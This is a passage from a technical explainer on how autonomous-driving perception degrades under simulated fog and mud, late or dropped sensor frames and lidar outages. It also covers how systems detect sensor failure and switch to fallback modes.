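$$I' = I(1-M) + G * (I M)$$

The software cuts out the blocked area before the filter blurs it, so some of the area's brightness leaks across the edge. On an evenly grey wall, pixels just inside a straight edge would be about half as bright as they should be, and pixels just outside about one and a half times as bright. Real haze doesn't cause this jump in brightness. Occluded nuScenes reduces the problem by softening the mask first.

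Mud is a harsher test than haze because it can block the lens completely. Even water often produces opaque areas in practice, according to *WoodScape*. Dirt also tends to stay in one place, as *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out. A test that picks a new mask for each image moves the blind spot around, so it doesn't reproduce the way real mud keeps hiding the same part of the view.

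Real water allows a more realistic test. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers dripped water on one camera's lens and kept a second camera's lens clean. The two cameras recorded the same scene at the same time, though from slightly different positions.

Randomly removing lidar points imitates fog poorly, because fog weakens distant returns much more than near ones. Suppose fog lets 98% of the light through per metre. A pulse reflected by an object 10 metres away travels 20 metres and keeps $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of its energy. For an object 50 metres away, it keeps $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. Random removal thins out near and distant objects by the same share, so it probably understates how much fog shortens a lidar's range.

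The blocked-angle fault in Occluded nuScenes is a better model of mud than random point loss. A patch of mud that blocks 30 degrees of a lidar's view removes only about 8% of its directions, but every object in that sector loses all its points. When Yu and colleagues gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its points, TransFusion lost nearly half its mAP. BEVFusion lost only 7% when 60% of its points were removed at random. These are different detectors, but the gap is too large to ignore.

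Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated faults only approximate real ones and that the most extreme settings are stress tests. Like tests with deleted data, these simulations are good evidence of which sensor a detector relies on, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a car would lose on a foggy or muddy road.

### How far things move in 100 milliseconds

Late data are undamaged but describe the wrong moment. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second, so in 100 milliseconds it moves

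$$13.9 \times 0.1 \approx 1.39 \text{ metres}$$

Suppose a camera faces sideways from this car and its image is 100 milliseconds older than the lidar frame. If the software projects the laser points onto the image without any correction, an object at distance $Z$ appears out of place by

$$\Delta u = \frac{f \times 1.39}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. An image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. The laser points from a pedestrian 10 metres away then land about 159 pixels to one side of her, and at 30 metres about 53 pixels. In both cases the error is almost three times her width, if she is half a metre wide, so her points fall on whatever is next to her in the image.

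The same delay affects a forward-facing camera much less. For a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and three metres to the side, it shifts the points by about six pixels, less than a third of her width.

Correcting for the car's own movement removes most of this error for stationary objects, but not for other road users. In 100 milliseconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only 14 centimetres, but another car at 50 km/h moves 1.39 metres.

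Some misalignment remains even when no data are late, because a spinning lidar scans different objects at different times. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset from cars that share sensor data, matching frames by timestamp left objects an average of 61.5 pixels out of place. Aligning each object separately reduced the average only to 49.8 pixels.

### Zoox's test with late camera images

Zoox's robotaxis carry several lidars, cameras and radars. The lidars and cameras take ten readings a second in step with each other, but processing and transmission can still delay one kind of data more than another. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, define the staleness of camera data as

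$$t^s_C = T_C^{\text{on-time}} - T_C^{\text{current}}$$

$T_C^{\text{current}}$ is when the camera took the newest image that has arrived. $T_C^{\text{on-time}}$ is when it should have taken an image to match the newest data from all the sensors. If the matching image is from 12.4 seconds into a drive and the newest one to arrive is from 12.3 seconds, the staleness is 100 milliseconds.

Fan and colleagues logged data timing on a vehicle for 30 minutes at a busy scene, which they chose to stress the system. Normally, an image's timestamp is up to 100 milliseconds earlier than the lidar frame's. In the log, either the camera or the lidar was sometimes late by one frame, or about 100 milliseconds, and the radar's offset from the lidar also stayed within one frame. The researchers chart the spread of these offsets but don't state what share of frames was late, so readers can learn from the log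 how late data can be but not how often delays happen.

They then used these delays in training. For each simulated example, the software keeps the lidar frame and labels and calculates when the matching image was due. It adds a random offset of up to 100 milliseconds in either direction to that time and takes the image closest to the result. Since images are 100 milliseconds apart, about half of these examples should keep the correct image. A quarter get the previous image, which imitates a late camera, and a quarter get the next one, which imitates a late lidar. The software shifts the radar data independently.

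The training set contained one simulated example for every 80 ordinary ones. A ratio of about one in 100 worked best, while one in five made the detector worse whether data arrived on time or late.

The baseline detector had the same design but was trained without simulated delays. Its training included modality dropout, so it could also work without a camera. Both detectors received the time difference between each laser or radar point and the image as an extra input. The table shows recall for each class, with precision for pedestrians in the last column. "Cyclists" includes motorcyclists.

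| Camera data | Delays in training | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians | Precision, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | no | 54.0% | 74.5% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| On time | yes | 53.6% | 74.6% | 37.5% | 22.9% |
| 100 ms late | no | 22.9% | 45.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 100 ms late | yes | 51.3% | 73.7% | 34.4% | 22.0% |
| Removed | no | 48.1% | 69.6% | 37.5% | 25.2% |

Removing the camera hardly changed the baseline's pedestrian recall, so the lidar and radar were enough to find these pedestrians. When the images arrived late, the baseline had the same lidar and radar data but missed most of the pedestrians. For every 100 real pedestrians, it found about six and output about 75 false boxes. The new training recovered nearly all of the loss and made performance almost no worse when data arrived on time.

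Fan and colleagues attribute the collapse to misalignment and suggest that small objects are more vulnerable to it. This explanation is probably incomplete. Their software already shifts the laser points to the image's timestamp to correct for the car's own movement, and a walking pedestrian moves only about 14 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. If the objects' movement were the main problem, one would expect detection of cars and cyclists to fall more than detection of pedestrians, but it fell less.

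The extra time input may be part of the cause. The baseline was trained only on the normal range of time differences, and late images gave it values outside that range. The same delay may therefore harm other detectors much less. Testing a baseline without this input would help to check this explanation, but the published results don't include one.

### Late lidar data

The published Zoox results for late data cover only the camera. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncBEV*, tested late lidar on nuScenes. They had to create the delays by substituting older lidar frames, because the dataset's makers had discarded badly synchronised scenes. The table shows mAP for CMT, one of the two detectors the team tested. They counted an object as moving if it travelled faster than 0.2 metres a second.

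| Version of CMT | Objects | On time | 250 ms late | 500 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | all | 70.3% | 35.9% | 24.8% |
| Corrected for the car's movement | all | 70.3% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Corrected for the car's movement | stationary | 61.0% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| Corrected for the car's movement | moving | 36.8% | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| With AsyncBEV | all | 69.8% | 68.3% | 66.4% |
| With AsyncBEV | moving | 36.8% | 35.4% | 32.3% |

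Correcting for the car's own movement almost eliminates the loss in mAP for stationary objects, but mAP for moving objects still falls by two thirds when the data arrive half a second late. The average over all objects hides much of this drop.

AsyncBEV is an added network that estimates a velocity for each grid cell from the camera and lidar features. It multiplies the velocity by the known delay and shifts the late features by the resulting distance. When the delay is zero, the shift is zero, so the network does little harm when data arrive on time. However, the delay must be known, so the timestamps have to be correct.

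Wang and colleagues also applied Zoox's method to CMT. With data half a second late, CMT scored 61.3%, better than with correction for the car's movement alone, but its score on data that arrived on time fell from 70.3% to 67.9%. Zoox had reported almost no such drop. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues used random delays of up to half a second throughout training, while Zoox used very few delayed examples and found that too many made performance worse.

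A detector's rank can also change with the delay. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), which tests vehicles that share sensor data over a network, the model that was most accurate with no delay was highly sensitive to late data, and another model, SlimComm, was the most stable. Real delays vary from frame to frame, so *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) tests shared lidar data with both fixed and irregular delays, with averages of 100, 300 and 500 milliseconds.

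### When to discard late data

Fan and colleagues recommend that a vehicle use late data while the delay is below a threshold, such as 150 milliseconds, and discard them if the delay is longer or the sensor fails completely. At ten frames a second, a 150-millisecond threshold accepts data one frame late and rejects data two frames late. The rule requires a detector trained with late data. The baseline would have done far better without the camera data even at a delay of 100 milliseconds.

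The 150 milliseconds is only an example. The published tests include delays of 0 and 100 milliseconds, so they don't show how late data must be before they are worse than no data. They also cover one model, which processes one camera's view at a time, on a private dataset that other researchers can't use to check the results.

Even with a delay of 100 milliseconds, keeping the camera data had mixed results. Compared with removing the camera, the newly trained detector had higher recall for cyclists (51.3% against 48.1%) and cars (73.7% against 69.6%), but lower recall for pedestrians (34.4% against 37.5%). Its precision was also lower for cars and pedestrians.

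The case for keeping late data is stronger for lidar. Fan and colleagues report that discarding lidar data reduces performance much more than discarding camera data, though they give no figures. On nuScenes, with lidar data half a second late, UniBEV scored 22.2% mAP without correction, 48.2% after correction for the car's movement and 57.1% with AsyncBEV. In its developers' earlier tests, it scored 35.0% with no lidar. The versions of UniBEV differ slightly, but lidar data appear to be worth keeping well beyond 150 milliseconds if the software corrects for the car's movement. Without that correction, old lidar data appear to be worse than none. A single threshold for every sensor would probably discard useful lidar data. With a longer threshold for lidar, the car would still estimate moving objects poorly unless the detector also corrected for their movement.

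## What do consecutive losses do that single-frame tests cannot show?

A car can lose ten lidar frames in a minute one at a time or all in a row. mAP and recall don't distinguish the two cases because they ignore the order of frames, but losing ten in a row can leave the car unable to stop in time.

Suppose the lidar delivers ten frames a second and a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead, just after a frame has arrived. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it loses one frame, it travels 2.8 metres before the next one arrives and has 22 metres left. If it loses ten in a row, it travels 15.3 metres and has less than ten left. (This assumes that no other sensor detects her, and it ignores the time the car needs to process a frame and apply the brakes.)

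### One loss rate, two patterns

Suppose this lidar loses 1% of its frames. It should deliver 36,000 frames an hour, so it loses 360 an hour, whether or not they are consecutive.

If the losses are independent, an outage of five or more frames starts wherever five losses follow a frame that arrived. The probability of this at any given frame is $0.99 \times 0.01^5$, so the expected number per hour is

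$$36{,}000 \times 0.99 \times 0.01^5 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is about one in 280,000 hours, or 32 years of non-stop driving.

Real outages tend to persist, as the measured gaps in running systems suggest. A two-state Markov model is a simple way to represent this. The sensor is either working or out, and its chance of changing state at the next frame depends only on its current state. Let $p$ be the probability that a working sensor goes out, and $r$ the probability that an outage ends. The average outage then lasts $1/r$ frames, so an average of ten frames means $r = 0.1$. In the long run, the sensor is out for a share of frames equal to

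$$\frac{p}{p+r}$$

Setting this to 1% gives $p = 1/990$. The sensor works 99% of the time, so outages start $36{,}000 \times 0.99 \times 1/990 = 36$ times an hour. An outage lasts at least five frames if it fails to end at four successive frames, which has a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The expected number of such outages per hour is therefore

$$36 \times 0.9^4 \approx 24$$

| | Independent losses | Outages averaging ten frames |
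|---|---|---|
| Frames lost per hour | 360 | 360 |
| Separate outages per hour | 356 | 36 |
| Outages of five frames or more | one in 280,000 hours | 24 per hour |

In the second pattern, about one outage an hour lasts 3.5 seconds or longer. Because longer outages contain more lost frames, a lost frame picked at random belongs to an outage of 19 frames on average.

The average of ten frames is invented, but the table shows why a loss rate alone provides so little information. A detector that processes each frame separately performs the same at the tenth lost frame as at the first, so its mAP would be about the same under both patterns. To measure the effects of an outage, an evaluation has to track the system over time.

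### Scoring late answers against a changed world

An early method for scoring a detector against the current scene came from research on slow detectors. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, pointed out that the street has changed by the time a detector has processed an image. Their evaluation compares the detector's output with the labels for the moment when the evaluator requests it, whereas an ordinary evaluation uses the labels for the image the detector processed.

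The recording is a stream of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and timestamps $t_i$. At any time $t$, the detector may use only images with $t_i \le t$. It can deliver an output whenever it finishes one, and $s_j$ is the time at which it delivers output $\hat{y}_j$. At every $t_i$, the evaluator looks up the most recent output,

$$\varphi(t_i) = \underset{j}{\arg\max}\; \{\, s_j : s_j < t_i \,\}$$

and compares $\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}$ with $y_i$. An old output therefore counts until a new one replaces it. The evaluator then calculates average precision from all these pairs in the usual way.

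A detector that takes 0.7 seconds per image and starts at time zero delivers its first output at 0.7 seconds and its second at 1.4 seconds. Just before the second arrives, the first describes the street as it was almost 1.4 seconds earlier. If the camera takes 30 images a second, the evaluator scores each output against about 21 successive images.

Li and colleagues tested this on 24 videos from two US cities, with hand-drawn boxes on every image. The first row below uses ordinary evaluation and the others use streaming evaluation.

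| Detector | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, ordinary evaluation | 700 ms | 38.0% |
| HTC | 700 ms | 6.2% |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth resolution | 31 ms | 6.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, half resolution | 57 ms | 12.0% |
| Mask R-CNN with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0% |
| Mask R-CNN with better timing and forecasts | 57 ms | 16.7% |
| The same, at three-quarters resolution | 93 ms | 17.8% |
| The same, with unlimited processors (simulated) | – | 20.3% |

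RetinaNet was fast enough to keep up with the camera, but only on images so small that it missed most objects. A slower detector did better even though it skipped images.

"Better timing" means that the detector sometimes waits for the next image. Suppose it finishes an image 25 milliseconds after the newest one arrived, and the next is due in 8 milliseconds. If it starts on the newest image immediately, its output will be based on an image that is 82 milliseconds old by delivery. If it waits, its output will come 8 milliseconds later, but the image will be only 57 milliseconds old.

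The forecasts helped most. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, to move each box to where the object should be by the time of the query. Unlimited processors added only 2.5 points, because they let the system process more images at once but don't shorten the delay for each image.

*Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to three-dimensional boxes from the six nuScenes cameras, as the ASAP benchmark (2023) did earlier. It uses labels at 12 frames a second instead of the usual two. In one comparison, a detector received two frames a second, and its mAP was 14.8% lower when it was scored at all 12 frames than when it was scored only at the keyframes.

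Peng and colleagues also tested detectors on different computers. On a desktop graphics processor, the camera detector StreamPETR ran at 26 frames a second and scored 39.1% mAP. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, it ran at 2.1 frames a second and scored 29.9%. Their own detector, LASP, fell only from 40.3% to 35.3%. LASP allows for irregular intervals between earlier frames and predicts each object's path for the time the detector will be busy. On the Orin, it scored 30.4% when they replaced these predicted paths with the last known positions and 33.1% when they assumed constant velocity.

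Both benchmarks penalize a detector for computing delay but not for lost input, because the cameras in these tests deliver every image on schedule. But lost frames also make the detector's newest output older. If ten consecutive frames are lost at ten frames a second, the last output becomes more than a second old, even if the detector needs no computing time.

Forecasting can partly compensate for missing frames, but less so as the outage continues. If a car ahead starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared just after the last frame, a constant-velocity forecast of its position is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds. That is 6 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and 1.5 metres after one second.

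### Random drops of camera and lidar

*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) tested lost input on the nuScenes validation scenes. At each moment, the software discarded the camera data with a probability of 10, 30 or 50%, and made a separate random choice for the lidar. Both sensors could therefore disappear at once, which should happen at 1, 9 and 25% of moments respectively. Most earlier tests excluded this case.

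ModalPatch itself is an add-on that fills in the missing data from memory. For each sensor, it stores the features from the last six frames. If the current frame is missing, a network estimates how the features have changed and adds the change to the latest ones:

$$\hat{F}_t = F_{t-1} + \tilde{F}_t$$

If the next frame is also missing, the prediction $\hat{F}_t$ replaces real features in the memory, so errors can accumulate. A second network improves each sensor's features with information from the other. It estimates how reliable the features are in each area and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. The host detector needs no retraining, and its output doesn't change when all the data arrive.

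The table shows mAP for four detectors, with and without the add-on.

| Detector | No drops | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 59.7% | 48.9% | 35.5% |
| with ModalPatch | 64.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% | 46.3% |
| BEVFusion | 68.7% | 60.7% | 43.3% | 27.7% |
| with ModalPatch | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.6% | 31.4% |
| CMT | 70.1% | 60.5% | 42.9% | 27.2% |
| with ModalPatch | 70.1% | 68.0% | 58.8% | 44.2% |
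| MEFormer | 71.5% | 62.9% | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| with ModalPatch | 71.5% | 68.7% | 59.0% | 44.1% |

Without the add-on, CMT beats UniBEV by almost six points on complete data and by less than one at a drop rate of 10%. At 30%, UniBEV is six points ahead of CMT and has the highest score of the four. The main reason is that CMT hardly works with cameras alone. With no lidar, it scored 0.3%, while UniBEV scored 35.0%. A ranking on complete data would therefore mislead an engineer whose vehicle loses a third of its frames. If the vehicle loses only 1%, the detector that ranks higher on complete data would probably still have the higher average score.

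The comparison is not quite fair. UniBEV has a built-in way of handling a missing sensor, and Li, Ma and Li used it, but they gave the other three detectors zeros in place of missing data. A rough calculation suggests that this hurt MEFormer, which its developers also designed for missing sensors. At a drop rate of 30%, both sensors work 49% of the time, each works alone 21% of the time and neither works 9% of the time. Weighting UniBEV's scores for these patterns gives

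$$0.49 \times 64.2 + 0.21 \times 58.2 + 0.21 \times 35.0 \approx 51\%$$

which is close to the measured 48.9%. The same calculation for MEFormer, with the single-sensor scores from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, gives about 57%. Its measured score was only 45.4%.

The close match for UniBEV also means that testing it with random drops added little to what tests of permanent loss had already shown. UniBEV keeps no memory between frames, so the order of the losses hardly matters.

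The order of frames matters for ModalPatch, which predicts features from earlier frames. It raised mAP by an average of 4.7 points at a drop rate of 10%, 11.1 points at 30% and 11.9 points at 50%. For CMT at 50%, this prediction accounted for 13.2 points of the gain, and combining the two sensors' features accounted for another 3.8. In one example with both sensors missing, UniBEV and CMT found nothing useful on their own, but with ModalPatch they still located some objects.

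But most of these outages were very short. When each frame has an independent 30% chance of being dropped, one sensor's average outage lasts 1.4 frames, and fewer than 1% of outages last five frames or more. Even at 50%, the average is two frames. The network could nearly always use a real frame from one or two steps earlier. Li, Ma and Li do not report accuracy by length of outage, so their results don't show how quickly the predictions would get worse in a ten-frame outage. A vehicle that loses 1% of its frames in long runs may be a harder test for this kind of memory than a simulation that drops 30% at random.

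The test also leaves out computing delay. The four detectors averaged 5.3 frames a second on a desktop graphics processor, or 4.9 with ModalPatch, so each output would be roughly 200 milliseconds old on delivery. The streaming benchmarks penalise that delay but, unlike the ModalPatch test, assume that every frame arrives.

### Gaps of several seconds

Programs that estimate a vehicle's own movement depend on earlier data even more than detectors do. In lidar-inertial odometry, the program updates its position estimate by adding up the acceleration and rotation that a motion sensor measures. It then corrects the estimate by matching each new lidar scan to a map of earlier scans, which it can't do during a lidar outage.

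An accelerometer also registers gravity, so the program needs an estimate of gravity's direction to subtract it. Some programs keep adjusting this estimate during the drive, and others fix it at the start. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Does Online Gravity Estimation Matter?*, built both versions of one program, FAST-LIO2, and kept everything else the same.

On twelve uninterrupted recordings, the two versions were practically equal. On average, fixing gravity lowered the vertical error by 0.1% and raised the three-dimensional position error by 0.1%, with 90% confidence intervals within ±2%. A team that tested only on complete data would have no reason to prefer one version to the other.

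The researchers then deleted all lidar scans for between one and five seconds out of every 20 in two recordings, one from a vehicle and one from a handheld device. The table shows the three-dimensional error. The values for fixed gravity are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Recording | Gap in every 20 s | Gravity adjusted | Gravity fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | none | 6.60 m | 6.55 m | −0.8% |
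| Vehicle | 1 s | 6.50 m | 6.47 m | −0.5% |
| Vehicle | 2 s | 6.27 m | 7.3 m | +16.8% |
| Vehicle | 3 s | 8.42 m | 18.5 m | +119.9% |
| Vehicle | 5 s | 13.65 m | 16.9 m | +23.8% |
| Handheld | 2 s | 0.52 m | 0.53 m | +1.5% |
| Handheld | 3 s | 0.54 m | 0.58 m | +7.3% |
| Handheld | 5 s | 4.07 m | 5.5 m | +34.5% |

With three-second gaps on the vehicle, the version with fixed gravity had more than twice the three-dimensional error of the other version and 93.1% more vertical error. Both differences appeared in all three repeated runs. Compared with uninterrupted data, the gaps increased the three-dimensional error by about 180% in the fixed-gravity version and 28% in the other.

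Long gaps are harmful partly because the error grows with the square of time. If the assumed direction of gravity is wrong by an angle $\varepsilon$, the position error after $T$ seconds without a lidar correction is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g \sin(\varepsilon)\, T^2$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. For an angle of one degree, this is 3 millimetres after 0.2 seconds (one lost frame at ten frames a second), 77 centimetres after three seconds and 2.1 metres after five.

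This formula explains only part of the difference between the versions. In a further test, Xu and colleagues started both versions from the same state before the outages. The versions' average estimates stayed equal through the first gap and separated only after the scans returned, because the two versions used the new scans differently. The gaps increased the difference in three-dimensional error by a median of 4.2 metres on the vehicle recording and 1.0 metre on the handheld one.

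An outage can therefore reduce accuracy even after every sensor is working again. The earlier overstatement formula uses the accuracy at moments when all sensors are working. If that accuracy is measured on an uninterrupted recording, it will be too high for the seconds after an outage, and the formula will underestimate the overstatement.

The study has only two recordings with gaps, and the gap length needed to make a difference was not the same in both. In the vehicle results, the difference was smaller at five seconds than at three. Xu and colleagues suggest that matching a scan to the map may correct a large position error but leave part of a smaller one, though they did not measure this. The longer gaps also removed more data, since losing one second in 20 is a loss rate of 5% and losing five is 25%. A test that varied gap length at a constant loss rate would separate the two effects.

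Lidar data that was poorer but had no gaps did not separate the versions in the same way. Fixing gravity reduced the three-dimensional error by 4.0% when the researchers cut the vehicle lidar's range to 20 metres, but increased it by 3.5% when they kept only a 120-degree view to the front.

A vehicle with several lidars can avoid some gaps if its software uses whichever scans arrive. *M-LIO* (Das, Mahabadi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a program for Scania test vehicles with four lidars. The program combines scans whose timestamps agree to within 10 milliseconds and, unlike the racing team's first program, doesn't need a scan from every lidar. If only one lidar has delivered a scan, the program uses that one.

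### From lost frames to a stopped car

A driving system usually acts on detections from several frames. A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame, a predictor uses this history to estimate where the object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. A lost frame can cause errors at each step.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) followed lost frames through these steps in open-source driving software. The frames reached the computer, but the lidar detector was too slow to process them all. When the researchers played nuScenes recordings to Apollo, Baidu's driving system, its lidar detector took an average of 116 milliseconds per scan. Scans arrived every 50 milliseconds, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. The detector took longer when it found more objects.

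Pham and colleagues first tested the effect of dropped frames on a predictor called Trajectron++, using recorded scenes. Their tool, ADPerf, altered the lidar data to slow down the detector, estimated which frames the system would drop, and replaced each object's position in those frames with its previous one. The predicted paths of moving objects hardly changed. The largest average increase in error was 0.34 metres at the end of the path. They attribute this partly to the predictor never losing more than two frames in a row.

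ADPerf also ran a complete driving system, Autoware, in a simulator. The car had to travel 60 metres and move into the next lane, which took 30 seconds with eight other vehicles nearby. With four more vehicles, the car stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe.

A real-time system would drop frames that take longer than 100 milliseconds, and the share of such frames had risen from 13.8% to 23%. The tracker deletes an object if the detector has not reported it for more than a second, so some vehicles disappeared from the tracker and then returned as new objects with no history. The predictor made poor forecasts for them, and each time a forecast did not match the next detection, the planner had to calculate a new path. Replanning takes a lot of computing time, and once it happened frequently, the car froze.

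The detector was about as accurate in the second run as in the first, so its score would not have revealed the problem. The loss rate would not have predicted it either. If the system lost 23% of its frames independently, at ten frames a second, a run of ten losses would start about once in 87 hours:

$$36{,}000 \times 0.77 \times 0.23^{10} \approx \frac{1}{87} \text{ per hour}$$

A tracker loses objects within a short drive only if the dropped frames are bunched together or the detector also misses those objects in some of the frames it processes.

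This is a single demonstration, although Pham and colleagues say that other scenarios gave similar results. The four extra vehicles also made the traffic more difficult. Repeating the run with the same vehicles and a faster computer would show more clearly how much of the failure came from dropped frames.

In a much simpler experiment, Seshan (2020), then a tenth-grade student, built a physical model car at about one-thirtieth scale that used a camera to follow a black line at 0.25 metres a second. Every three seconds, he switched off the camera feed for a set time of up to one second. After longer outages, the car was further from the line and had to steer more sharply. With outages of 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, it left the line completely and crashed after 30 and 53 seconds respectively. The car had no other sensor and no way of predicting its path, so the exact limit means little for a full-size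 vehicle.

Both experiments are closed-loop tests, in which the car acts on its own estimates and its next sensor data depend on where it went. Almost all the detector tests described so far are open-loop: the system processes a fixed recording, and its output has no effect on what comes next. In nuScenes, a human driver kept the car on the road, so the first image after a simulated outage is from the correct lane, however badly the system would have steered during the outage. Seshan's car had to recover from wherever it had drifted. An open-loop test of a detector also has no planner to overload and no tracker that might lose an object.

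Closed-loop tests can also make an outage look less serious. A car that slows down when its lidar fails gains time, and a missed object does no harm if the car was never going to come near it. The results depend on the whole system, including settings outside the detector. If Autoware's tracker had kept tracking vehicles for two seconds after they were last detected, instead of one, the simulated car might have completed its lane change, but it might also have braked for vehicles that had already gone.

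## Can the system tell that its input has failed, and what do regulators require?

Degradation detection recognises when a sensor's data are missing or too poor to rely on. If a car's software detects that the lidar has failed, the car can slow down, rely on its other sensors or prompt a driver to take over. Otherwise, the car continues at the same speed, using an estimate of its surroundings that may leave out a pedestrian ahead.

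A system can fairly easily detect that its input has failed when a frame never arrives. This is much harder when the frame arrives on time but shows little except fog or glare. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's cars fail to detect such cases.

### Missing, late and frozen frames

The simplest check is a time-out, like the timer that cut the miniature car's motors after half a second without a command. Let $t$ be the current time and $t_f$ the time at which the sensor took its newest available frame. The software accepts the frame only while

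$$t - t_f \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the age limit. Take a lidar that scans ten times a second and whose frames need 50 milliseconds to reach the detector. Just before a new frame arrives, the newest one is already 150 milliseconds old, although nothing is wrong. One missing frame raises the maximum age to 250 milliseconds, and two in a row raise it to 350. The table shows what three age limits would do if the lidar lost 1% of its frames independently.

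| Age limit | Missing frames that trigger an alarm | Alarms per hour | Distance travelled at 50 km/h since the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 1 | 356 | 2.1 m |
| 250 ms | 2 in a row | 3.6 | 3.5 m |
| 350 ms | 3 in a row | one in 28 hours | 4.9 m |

Nearly all the alarms in the first row would be for gaps that end with the next frame. The longest limit almost eliminates these alarms, and the car travels only 2.8 metres further before an alarm. That limit would still catch most serious outages. In the earlier example, where outages average ten frames, it would catch about 29 of the 36 an hour and miss only those of one or two frames.

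The check depends on accurate timestamps. If a driver program stamps an image when it arrives instead of when the camera took it, a late image looks current. A frozen camera can also keep sending the same image with new timestamps. Comparing successive images catches this fault, because electronic noise makes images from a working camera differ slightly even when the car is parked.

An old frame can still be useful if the software can determine its age. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence through a World-Model-Centric Autonomous Racing* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless racing car that stores a short history of its own positions and movements. When a lidar or satellite position arrives late, the software applies it to the stored state closest to the time of measurement, or discards it if none is close enough. This works well for the car's own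 movement, which motion sensors record continuously, but the software has no such record of a pedestrian's movement.

### Blocked views

A frame from a muddy lens passes all of these checks, so the software has to assess the image itself. Glare leaves many pixels at maximum brightness. Fog and films of water weaken edges, and dirt stays in the same part of the image while the street moves past. But each sign also has harmless causes. A white lorry close to the camera produces a bright image with few edges, and the car's own bonnet stays in the same part of every frame.

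Developers can train a network on labelled examples to combine such signs into a confidence score that the image is degraded. The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Comparing two sensors can also reveal a failure. Suppose the radar has tracked a car 60 metres ahead for two seconds, while the camera detector detects nothing on the road. Either the camera can't see the car or the radar has picked up a reflection from something harmless, such as a metal sign. The disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor, or a record of which sensor has been missing objects lately, can help identify it.

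Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than it seems, because in fog the camera and the lidar may both miss a distant car and indicate that the road is empty.

### Missed degradation and false alarms

A degradation detector can miss a degradation, so the software carries on as normal with data too poor to rely on. It can also raise a false alarm when the data are good enough. Lowering the threshold for reporting a problem reduces missed degradations but causes more false alarms.

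In this invented example, the software checks a camera once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, and the images are too poor to use at 1% of the checks.

| Threshold | Degraded images caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 95%, false alarm at 1% of good images | 34 | 2 | 36 | 49% |
| High: catches 75%, false alarm at 0.1% of good images | 27 | 9 | 4 | 88% |

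Good images are so much more common than failed ones that even a 1% false-alarm rate makes half of all alarms wrong. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because software that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. Fog lasts, so the nine misses in the second row may be consecutive, which would mean nine seconds of driving without a warning.

A missed degradation can lead directly to a crash. False alarms mostly do harm gradually, as when a driver who gets a pointless warning every few minutes starts to ignore the warnings, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway immediately risks a collision from behind. These harms push developers to raise the threshold for an alarm, which causes more missed degradations.

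A correct alarm can also come too late. At 30 metres a second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 45 metres before braking begins, so a warning one second before impact would leave no time to brake. To stop in time, the driver needs the alarm at least 109 metres before a stationary obstacle, or 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it.

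### Slowing down and stopping

After an alarm, the car needs a fallback mode, a restricted way of operating that is safe with the data it still has. The mildest option is to slow down. If the remaining sensors detect obstacles up to a distance $d$, the car should be able to stop within it:

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Here $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and the same brakes, a detection range of 100 metres allows about 123 km/h, while a range of 30 metres allows about 62 km/h. To choose a speed this way, the software needs its sensors' detection range in the current conditions.

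Shan and colleagues give a complete rule for choosing a fallback mode. Their car reached 256 km/h on the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi, and no driver could take over. The safety software monitors the sensors used to estimate the car's position and movement, and selects one of three modes. In normal mode, the car drives without extra restrictions. In degradation mode, it slows down and plans more cautiously. In emergency stop mode, it brakes immediately and keeps its current heading as far as possible.

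Each sensor has an availability flag, which is 1 if its signal is valid and up to date and 0 otherwise. The car has two sources of absolute position: satellite navigation and matching lidar scans to a map. One is enough, so the position flag is

$$s_{\text{position}} = s_{\text{satellite}} \lor s_{\text{lidar}}$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The rule also uses flags for the motion sensor, for the wheel-speed sensors and for a separate speed sensor made by the company Kistler. It leads to these modes:

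| What is missing | Mode |
|---|---|
| Nothing | normal |
| Satellite position only | normal |
| Lidar position only | normal |
| Both position sources | emergency stop |
| Kistler speed sensor only | degradation |
| Wheel speeds | emergency stop |
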